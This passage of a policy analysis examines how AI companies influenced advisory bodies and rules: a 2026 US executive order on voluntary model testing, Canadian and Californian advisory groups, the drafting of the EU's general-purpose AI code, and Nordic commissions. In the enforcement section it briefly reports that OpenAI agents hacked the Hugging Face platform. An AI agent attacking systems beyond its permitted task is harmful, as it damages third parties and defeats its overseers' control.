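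The science council's report should allow a rare comparison with the Homeland Security board's advice, because Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD sat on the board and now sit on the council. In 2024 the board recommended independent assessments of high-risk models. If the council's report omits such assessments, the change of government and of chair would be a more likely reason than the presence of chip makers, since they sat on both bodies.

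### The testing order of May and June 2026

The clearest recent case of industry influence on American AI policy happened outside any advisory body, although it nearly led to the creation of one. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos, because of its hacking ability. In early May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models. The order would set up a working group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). White House officials had already told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026).

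The draft that emerged later in May was mild. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked copy, most of which dealt with the government's own computer security. Under one section, agencies would design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government and "trusted partners" early access so that they could find and fix software weaknesses before the model's public release. The National Security Agency would lead the classified tests that set the threshold. The draft stated that nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing.

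The White House invited the heads of five companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, then cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

Sacks had called Trump that morning. He had left as the White House's AI adviser in March but still attended official briefings on the order, where he reportedly said that he would not oppose voluntary testing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks then warned Trump that the scheme would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. The draft's disclaimer met the first objection only formally, since companies may feel unable to refuse a voluntary test,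 and it could not stop a later president from making the tests compulsory.

Zuckerberg and Musk also spoke to Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) puts both conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before the cancellation. But Musk said he had talked to Trump only after the decision and didn't know what was in the order. Semafor reported that the lobbying worked because it appealed to officials who wanted AI to advance quickly, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office.

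The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the order. They had already been sending models to the government for testing, so the scheme would have burdened them less than companies that had not. On the last morning, though, Trump heard mainly from opponents of the order.

On 2 June Trump signed an order after all, without a ceremony. It kept the voluntary scheme and the statement that it created no compulsory licence. The main visible change was that it allowed for government access up to 30 days before release, where the May draft had allowed up to 90. The two periods may not be directly comparable, because according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the 30 days end when a model is released to trusted partners, who may get it well before the public does.

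Reporters disagreed about how much had changed. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two versions "nearly identical", while Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, described the first as broader. Both descriptions are fair, because the second version kept the structure of the first but no longer leaves time for a test that takes two months.

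Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the signed order. O'Brien (2026) also quotes an objection in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* from Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who feared that the National Security Agency's wide discretion would let a government punish companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic. The administration finished the detailed testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it, and called the result a "de facto" licensing system, which Sacks had warned of in May.

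The case is suggestive but incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. Sacks acted to stop the order, and the signing stopped within hours. That is good evidence that he affected the timing, but weaker evidence that he affected the content, because Trump had his own reasons to dislike the draft. One source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". Government departments were also fighting over who should run the tests, and some people in the industry objected to the Treasury's leading role. Nobody has published the successive drafts that could show who cut 90 days to 30.

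The harm to the public is also debatable. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security was worth the delay, though Frazier had earlier helped propose a similar testing period. They accepted that a 90-day delay is a real drawback in a fast race and that the government might not be able to test so many models. A shorter period could be the better policy even if the people who lobbied for it had selfish reasons.

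Membership of the science council was a poor guide to influence in this episode. Musk had no seat but still reached the president. Zuckerberg and Sacks had seats but used the telephone instead, and there is no sign that the council discussed the order. Altman and Amodei had no seats, but their companies knew the plans weeks ahead. Removing every executive from the council in April would probably not have changed what happened in May.

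The episode also gives some support to formal advice. A working group that included Meta, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI could have heard the objection about licensing in early May, and the companies that favoured testing could have answered it. Members would also have had to explain their reasons to people who knew the subject. But a working group can't stop a member from calling the president afterwards. Sacks had already taken part in the official briefings, and his objection did not come up there.

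### Canada's task force and councils

In September 2025 Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, launched an AI Strategy Task Force and gave its members about a month to collect ideas for a new national strategy. Published accounts differ slightly on its size, but the launch list had 26 names. The members included founders of software companies, venture investors, professors, a banker and a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency. The government sorted them into themes. The three people on safety and public trust were an executive at Cohere, Canada's best-known AI developer, and two people from universities. The head of LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, worked on the security theme.

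Members of the task force made their own submissions instead of writing a joint report, so nobody could present a company's proposal as the finding of the whole group. But this also meant officials had to choose among dozens of ideas that no one had tested against each other.

Nichols (2026), in *Federal government launches new national AI council*, gives two examples of those ideas. The economist and investor Ajay Agrawal suggested "moonshot" AI projects that would lead to wider infrastructure. Patrick Pichette, then a venture capitalist, wanted Canada to announce that it would become the world's cheapest place for safe data centres. A minister could tell from either proposal what to do next. However, neither is mainly about safety, and Pichette's depends on a cost forecast that an official would need to check with someone outside the industry. They may still be good economic policy, which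 was what the government had asked for.

Civil liberties groups, unions and academics objected in an open letter that the month was too short and the membership leaned too far towards industry. Some of them later organised their own consultation. More than 11,000 people also responded to the government's request for public comments, and officials used language models, including some from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to help sort the responses. Task force members could develop their proposals at length and under their own names, so a person who wrote in about a risk that few others mentioned had much less chance of reaching a minister than a member did.

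The strategy followed in June 2026 and aimed for faster adoption, strong Canadian companies and computing infrastructure under Canadian control. These goals are close to what the business members wanted, but also to the themes the government had set before anyone gave advice. The task force may have supplied details for a policy whose direction was already fixed.

In October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed a smaller National Council on AI to guide the strategy. Agrawal and Pichette had both served on the task force, though Pichette had by then become head of a new government agency for digital services. The other members include Bengio, the AI governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, a former national security adviser, a McKinsey adviser and the head of Canada's largest pension fund. None of the 13 members represents a union, and none works for a frontier developer. But Jordan Jacobs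 co-founded Radical Ventures, an early investor in Cohere, and Sanja Fidler, who used to lead an Nvidia laboratory, has started a company that builds AI models of the physical world.

Carney's office describes the council's advice as independent, and Carney said it would cover both managing the risks of AI and seizing the opportunities. Bengio and Hadfield know the research on catastrophic risk as well as almost anyone, so the council won't overlook that subject through ignorance. But it could still spend little time on it, because the members have to advise on an existing strategy that mostly concerns growth, and two AI safety experts would have limited influence in meetings about topics such as data centres.

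In early 2025, the Canadian government also set up the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, with Bengio as chair, to advise it on the risks of AI systems and on research to reduce them. Researchers lead the group, and its mandate covers the advice that the task force mostly left out, but its work has been much less visible. Canada has therefore put most of its safety expertise in one group and most of its economic advice in others. Bengio's seat on the new council may be the strongest link between them. If ministers mainly read the economic advice, the safety group will make little difference, however well qualified it is.

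### California's working group

The closest thing to a contrast is California's working group on frontier AI, which had no developer among its leaders. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He then chose the working group's leaders: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

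The group had ties to industry through Li, who had founded an AI company, World Labs. She was also one of the best-known critics of SB 1047 and had publicly opposed the safety bill before the veto. The governor chose her to advise him on what to do instead just after he rejected the bill.

Even so, the group's June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and tests, report harmful incidents, and open their models to outside assessment. It also recommended legal protection for employees who raise concerns and for researchers who probe models in good faith. The report said that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks had grown since the veto. It cited tobacco companies, which knew about harms long before the public did, to explain why governments should not depend on what an industry chooses to reveal.

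This report is the strongest in the table on coverage and candour. It discussed weapons and loss of control, and treated uncertainty about them as a reason to use laws to collect evidence. It was less usable because it gave principles but left the thresholds and penalties to legislators.

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in early 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for public computing. In July, after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and said the report had guided the changes. The bill changed after the report and in the direction it advised, which is good evidence that the report influenced it.

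The academic-led group had recommended outside scrutiny, and the July version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before Newsom signed the bill in September. Technology trade groups had lobbied against the bill, while Anthropic had endorsed it, so companies could argue their case to legislators without having seats on the advisory group. The final law requires developers to disclose more about their safety work but mostly does not require anyone independent to check it.

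### How mandates limit the comparison

The bodies had different jobs, so California's example doesn't show that academics give good safety advice and executives don't. Newsom asked for and received advice on governing frontier models, while Canada asked its task force for a growth strategy and Homeland Security asked about infrastructure.

President Biden's science council, PCAST, shows how much this matters. Two of its three co-chairs in April 2024 came from universities, the California Institute of Technology and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) records that they presented a report for approval, *Supercharging Research*, on how AI could help scientists meet global challenges. The report is about benefits because the council had chosen to write about AI as a tool for science. Someone who judged it by its coverage of runaway AI would fail it, as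 they would many of the industry-heavy bodies.

A trade mandate has a similar effect. In December 2024 the President's Export Council (2024), which business leaders dominate, sent Biden recommendations on developing and regulating AI. The council recommended ethical practices and worker training, but presented its aims as innovation, growth and international competitiveness. One would expect an export council to have those aims whoever sat on it.

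Timing also makes the comparison harder. The California group started after a public fight over a specific bill, when the legislature was ready to act and developers' objections were already on record. The Homeland Security board finished its framework after its opponents had won an election. Good advice was therefore much more likely to become law in California, regardless of who wrote it.

A far better test would be to give two bodies with different members the same question and deadline, which no government in North America has tried. The Super Intelligence Force has already asked a council of executives to report on three kinds of risk, and it could cheaply put the same three questions to a panel of independent researchers before February.

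## How far did developers' access shape the European Union's AI rules?

European officials published successive drafts of their most important AI guidance, so outsiders can trace changes that would probably have stayed private in the United States or Canada. Critics say companies were responsible for many of those changes.

### Red lines in the High-Level Expert Group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and recommend policy. Nearly half of its 52 members came from companies and business associations, including Google, IBM and SAP. About a third were academics, and the rest came from consumer and digital rights groups, a union confederation and public bodies. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia.

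Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, described the drafting in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the guidelines came out in April 2019. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando, had spent months on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included autonomous weapons, social scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger wrote that Ala-Pietilä asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and that many industry members, along with others who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines use the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

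Metzinger called the outcome "ethics washing", though he thought the guidelines were the best of their kind in the world. Luciano Floridi, another philosopher in the group, was more positive, and wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they gave a clear benchmark for judging AI systems. His praise is compatible with Metzinger's account of the drafting. In its December 2018 draft, the group told readers that members disagreed about the critical concerns and asked for comments on them, which supports part of that account.

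Still, this is one member's recollection, and even by that account industry wasn't solely to blame. A company researcher helped write the red lines, and some members from outside industry helped remove them. The softer wording in 2019 also didn't settle what the law would say. Two months later the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act now prohibits social scoring. The Act excludes military systems, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons, and it doesn't ban AI that people can't understand or control. That last red line would have mattered most to today's frontier developers. But a literal ban on AI that nobody fully understands would have covered most modern systems, so a member with no financial interest could also have opposed it.

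### Who could speak to the drafters

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, its term for the companies that develop them and place them on the market. All providers must document their models and have a copyright policy. Those whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the frontier developers, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act gives little detail on how to do this and leaves the rest to a code of practice. The code is voluntary and gives providers a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act (Gil Gasiola, *The GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way.

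The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists their four working groups as transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Nine of the 13 worked on safety. The title page of the final safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists three chairs: the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. No developer drafted the code, so any developer influence had to come through the chairs and vice-chairs or the officials above them.

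Almost 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting for the European Union's general-purpose AI code on 30 September 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment on each draft in working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. Providers could do the same, and the Commission also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs because they were the code's "main addressees". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft, and by late March 2025 the chairs were holding the fourth round.

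*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and lobbying papers the groups obtained. It describes working group meetings in which ordinary participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool. Others voted on the questions, and officials normally took the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting, and the deadline to request a speaking slot on a document could fall before anyone had seen the document. Sources said the other participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops that officials had promised. Civil society organisations got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

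In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber them. Corporate Europe Observatory put the number of approved organisations at nearly 400, while a reported list of those invited to the provider workshops had only a few dozen names, 15 of them American companies. But a company that can question a chair directly can raise its concerns even when it is outnumbered.

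The Commission rejected the charge that providers had "structural advantages". Its spokesperson told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that everyone had an equal chance to take part "through the same channels". The Commission's own description of the workshops contradicts this, because providers had every channel that the others had, plus one more. The Commission could have defended the extra channel instead, and there is a decent case for it.

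### What changed between drafts

The second draft came out on 19 December 2024, the third on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025, two months after the legal deadline. The table compares three provisions across these versions.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control | Providers must assess | Providers must assess | Providers must assess |
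| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Providers must assess | Optional | Not on the default list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the provider's terms of use |

The change on discrimination has the best-documented link to lobbying. Google and Microsoft each sent papers to EU member states asking, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft included that change. Corporate Europe Observatory took the shared wording as proof that the two rivals coordinated their positions. The companies may instead have copied it from a trade association, but the effect for officials is similar, since the matching papers amount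 to one piece of advice.

The third draft also made the assessment of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images optional. About sixteen organisations and researchers protested in an open letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*. It answers several arguments for the change, including that the code would be easier to follow if it built on the safety frameworks many companies already had. The signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks cited in the draft ignored human rights and child abuse material, so a code built on them would have the same gaps. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had described this tactic.

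Another argument was that harms such as discrimination arise mostly when a company builds a product with a model, for example a tool that sorts job applications, so that company should check for them. The signatories answered that how a developer trains a model also affects these risks, and that the Act requires developers to deal with systemic risks whatever duties others have. If developers did not check for these harms, the companies building products would have to test for flaws in a model whose training they know little about.

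The hardest question to settle is whether the Act's definition of systemic risk covers discrimination. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one, so on a literal reading discrimination may not qualify. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and several politicians who negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that the narrow reading was wrong. The drafters could still have moved discrimination off the list for legal reasons rather than to please anyone.

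A non-profit source told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation, though far less than it resisted the copyright rules. The requirement survived, but in the third draft outside assessors would examine only the systemic risks that the provider itself had identified, an important limit that the letter's signatories pointed out. The final text puts four risks on every provider's list, including cyberattacks and loss of control, so a company can't exclude them from outside assessment by leaving them off.

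The final text lets a provider do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organisations can test frontier models. Providers also judge the results against their own criteria for acceptable risk, which they set in advance. If an outside evaluator finds that a model gives substantial help with a cyberattack, the company still decides whether that risk is acceptable.

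Companies could also lose ground, as they did on copyright. The third draft weakened the second draft's duty to check third-party datasets for copyright problems to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and dropped the ban on infringing uses. The final text brought back a version of the ban. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that a lobbyist for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, complained that the copyright provisions had got worse. The lobbyist also thought the whole code was still too prescriptive, but accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures.

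The least visible changes to the Code of Practice came at the end of drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published in late June 2025, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit, wrote that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They called this a threat to the whole process. After the code was published, five members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing and reducing risk. They wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on the changes. One of the five, Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions", but that he and his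 colleagues had also secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

### Does the evidence amount to capture?

Unequal access is not enough to prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard. The first requirement is an account of the public interest, which the code's critics can at least provide by judging the code against the AI Act.

The evidence on discrimination is fairly strong. The third draft was clearly weaker than the second, and Google and Microsoft asked for that exact change in their papers. But the evidence doesn't show that their requests caused it. The companies addressed the papers to member states, not to the chairs, and nobody outside the workshops knows what they said there. The drafters also had their own legal argument for the change. Political pressure came from several directions as well. The new Commission wanted lighter rules, and in February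 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Around the same time, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft might still have been weaker than the second if Google and Microsoft had said nothing.

The evidence on catastrophic risks suggests that developers had less influence there. The duties to assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in every draft shown in the table, and outside evaluation remained despite industry's objections. The nine safety experts who controlled the text may have been hard to persuade on the subjects they knew best. The leading developers may also have resisted less because they already tested for these dangers, which made the duty less of a burden than a new one on discrimination would have been. The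 two explanations are hard to separate, and only the first is a reason for confidence in the process.

The allegation about the final weeks is serious but almost impossible to assess from outside. If a company saw the last draft early and a transparency rule was then dropped, the sequence is consistent with capture. Outsiders could establish more only if someone published the version that providers saw, their comments on it and the version that followed. Corporate Europe Observatory's claim of unequal access holds up. Its larger claim, that companies used this access to get a much weaker code, is plausible for the code's treatment of discrimination but unproven for the safety chapter as a whole. Its report also came out before the final text, which reversed part of what it criticised.

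### Why give providers more access at all?

Providers have to carry out whatever the code says, and they know better than the drafters what is feasible. A workshop with a few dozen companies is a much better place to answer questions about feasibility than an online plenary of 1,000 people. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, which signed the open letter against the third draft, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise". The Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society, but the Commission had included it while giving providers direct access.

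A voluntary code also depends on companies agreeing to sign it. One civil society representative said the code would be "a joke" if they refused, so the drafters had to offer them enough to secure their signatures. The signatories of the open letter feared that this put the chairs under "huge pressure" to cut the text down.

Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was conceding more than it needed to. It could make the code generally valid without anyone's signature, and companies that refused to sign would still have to obey the Act if they wanted to sell in Europe. They also doubted claims that a rule can't work. Google once said it couldn't handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year in response. This is one example, picked by critics, and some industry complaints about feasibility are surely correct. But the example suggests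 that officials should ask for evidence of cost that others can check.

These arguments support holding the workshops, but not keeping them secret. The chairs could have heard the same engineers and then circulated minutes with the trade secrets removed, so that a civil society group, or a rival company with a cheaper safeguard, could challenge what the engineers said. The case for showing providers the final text early is even weaker. By then the drafters had heard from providers at length, and a last check for technical errors could have included a few independent engineers.

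### The consultants

The AI Office also hired consultants. In July 2024, *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that they would manage the drafting process. The contract went to Wavestone, a French consultancy, with the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the three organisations prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising hundreds of comments gives a contractor some influence over which ones a busy chair reads.

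Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while the drafting was under way. Accenture, which sells AI services and works with several large developers, had bought Intellera in April 2024. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, which charged such members €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

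Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued the Commission should have rejected the bid, because its own tender ruled out contractors with conflicting interests that might affect the work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, thought that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem even when they are legal. It is also unclear which way the bias would run, because Wavestone also advised companies on how to comply with the AI Act, and a firm that sells compliance advice may benefit from complicated rules.

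It is unclear whether the complaint ever led to an inquiry. In 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described three ongoing inquiries about AI, none of which concerned the consultants (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). A 2023 case is an encouraging precedent for the campaigners. During an inquiry into a study of merger policy, the Commission cancelled its contract with a consultancy that specialised in competition law, because people might see the results as biased. The Ombudsman then closed the case. But the merger study could be redone, while the consultants' work on the code was largely finished by the time anyone complained.

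Two other complaints got further. A member of the European Parliament had pointed to possible discrepancies between the Act and the code, including on energy use. The Ombudsman closed an inquiry on that subject in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Corporate Europe Observatory had complained separately about the private organisations that write technical standards under the Act. In November, Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how those standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

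### Signatures and enforcement

Most leading Western developers signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list includes neither Meta nor any Chinese developer. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before there was a final text, that it wouldn't sign, so its refusal is weak evidence about the content. xAI's choice is more informative because it rejected the rules on copyright and transparency but accepted those on catastrophic risk. That fits the idea that the catastrophic risk rules stayed fairly close to what developers were already doing.

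The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the code adequate, and signatories got an informal one-year grace period during which the AI Office would treat incomplete compliance as good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand access to frontier models, but Stan (2026) points out in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit is small.

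The first real test came quickly, after OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July and Anthropic had incidents of its own. By November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The code requires providers to report serious incidents, so it is a little worrying that officials still had to ask for a count. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that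 month.

Providers still have a privileged channel. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce to help them apply the code consistently. Its members are the companies that signed, so it is about as close as the EU comes to a developer-dominated body, although the AI Office chairs it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, officials discussed how information about the real-world use of models could help them assess systemic risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, that signatories will see any update and decide whether to sign it, and that they may withdraw at any time. Bargaining over signatures can therefore start again at each revision.

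### The Advisory Forum

Article 67 of the AI Act provides for a broader source of advice, an Advisory Forum with members from industry, start-ups, smaller companies, civil society and universities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, between smaller and larger companies. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the three European standards organisations have permanent seats.

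Applications to join the Advisory Forum closed in September 2025. In April 2026, with the forum still not set up, 30 organisations and five individual researchers wrote to the head of the AI Office to ask for a timetable. In the letter, which appears in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, they said that officials were already settling questions such as which uses of AI to prohibit and which to class as high-risk, and that without a forum only groups with good contacts in Brussels could follow the discussions. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) adds that the Commission had discussed the "AI Omnibus", a package of changes to the Act, in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry.

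The Commission named the members on 1 June 2026, choosing 174 from more than 700 applications. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that 36 of them represent registered non-profits. ECNL, which coordinated the April letter and has a seat, objected that this was only a fifth. The figure doesn't prove that business has a majority, because academics and public bodies also count as non-commercial. It also doesn't show that officials favoured companies. Whether they did depends on who applied, as with the EU committees that Rasmussen and Gross studied, and a breakdown of the applications would help to answer that question.

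The Forum first met on 19 June and again on 16 November, when it adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one for each side. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* names them as Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. Neither works for a frontier developer. Members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for their first advice. They write opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, so officials largely control the agenda.

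Much of the advice on frontier models will come from outside the Forum. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a separate Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to work on general-purpose models, systemic risks and evaluation methods. The Forum's members can still comment on how officials apply the Act to these models. But by the time they had agreed on their own rules, the developers' taskforce had been meeting for months, and the prohibitions, the code and the Omnibus had gone ahead without their input.

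## When have corporatist bodies made good policy?

Companies that signed the EU's AI code meet officials in their own taskforce, and most of their critics give advice elsewhere. Corporatist countries put opposing interests on the same body and expect them to bargain. Employers and unions in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands have helped make policy this way for decades, mostly on working life. nordics.info's *Corporatism and the Nordic countries* points out that Nordic corporatism also covers farming, traffic and the environment.

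### How the bargain is meant to work

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a large interest group might ask for better policies than a small one. He considered groups that seek favours, such as protection from competition, that make their members richer and the country poorer. If a group's members earn 1% of national income and bear 1% of any national loss, a favour worth €1 million to them is worth having unless it costs the country more than €100 million. A federation whose members earn a third of national income, and bear a third of any loss, should drop the same request once the cost passes €3 million. Olson called such broad organisations "encompassing", and although they can still be selfish, they have much more reason to avoid wasteful policies.

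A broad federation also has to control its members. If it promises wage restraint and its member unions then strike for higher pay, employers get nothing for their concessions. Regular meetings help, because anyone who breaks a promise this year has to bargain with the same people next year.

The government must also be ready to act alone. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for talks in which everyone knows that the state can impose a solution if the talks fail. In November 1982, for example, a new Dutch government threatened to freeze wages. Within weeks, employers and unions signed the Wassenaar Agreement, in which unions accepted wage restraint in return for shorter working hours. Such a threat works only on people who would dislike the imposed solution. If failure means that no law passes, those who like things as they are can wait.

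### Who sits on Scandinavian commissions

Nordic governments often appoint a temporary commission to study a problem and propose a policy. *Experts in governance* (Christensen, Hesstvedt and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 6,700 commissions in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland between 1971 and 2018. The role of academics developed quite differently in the four countries, so results from one may not hold for the others.

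Christensen and Hesstvedt (2018) found in *Expertisation or greater representation?* that academics' share of seats on Norwegian government commissions rose from 7% in the 1970s to 26% in the 2010s. The number of seats for interest groups fell from 236 to 98, mainly because the government appointed far fewer commissions. Interest groups' share of the seats grew until about 2000 and then fell to 16%. Civil servants' share fell much more, from between 40% and 50% to about 30%. Christensen and Hesstvedt found little evidence that academics had crowded out interest groups overall, although the groups did lose share on finance and education commissions.

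The table gives the makeup of Norwegian policy commissions over the whole period from 1972 to 2016. Politicians, lawyers and others held the remaining seats.

| Ministry that appointed the commission | Civil servants | Interest groups | Academics | Company staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | 36% | 42% | 10% | 2% |
| Industry and trade | 36% | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| Finance | 45% | 19% | 17% | 4% |
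| Environment | 51% | 10% | 15% | 2% |
| Education | 33% | 8% | 18% | 1% |
| All ministries | 42% | 17% | 13% | 2% |

Private company employees held about 2% of the seats on Norwegian commissions, and only 10% on commissions about industry and trade. On Canada's AI task force, more than half of the members came from business. Norwegian companies took part mainly through their associations, which have to settle disagreements among their members before they speak. The study counts business associations together with unions and campaign groups, so it doesn't show how many seats business had in total.

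The effect of these changes on the advice is harder to determine. Christensen and Hesstvedt, in *The influence of advisory commissions on policy debates*, counted citations to the reports of nearly 1,600 Norwegian commissions and found that those with more academics had more impact on policy debates. Citations measure attention, though, and people cite even reports they think are wrong. Governments may also appoint more academics when a subject is already controversial.

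*A Hidden Epistocracy on Public Committees?* examined 256 Norwegian reports from 1996 to 2009 and found that academics were less likely than other committee members to record a dissent. They may have dissented less because they had already won the argument in private, or because they wanted to appear neutral and kept their doubts to themselves. A minister should trust a report more if its academics won the argument than if they hid their doubts, but a count of dissents can't show which happened.

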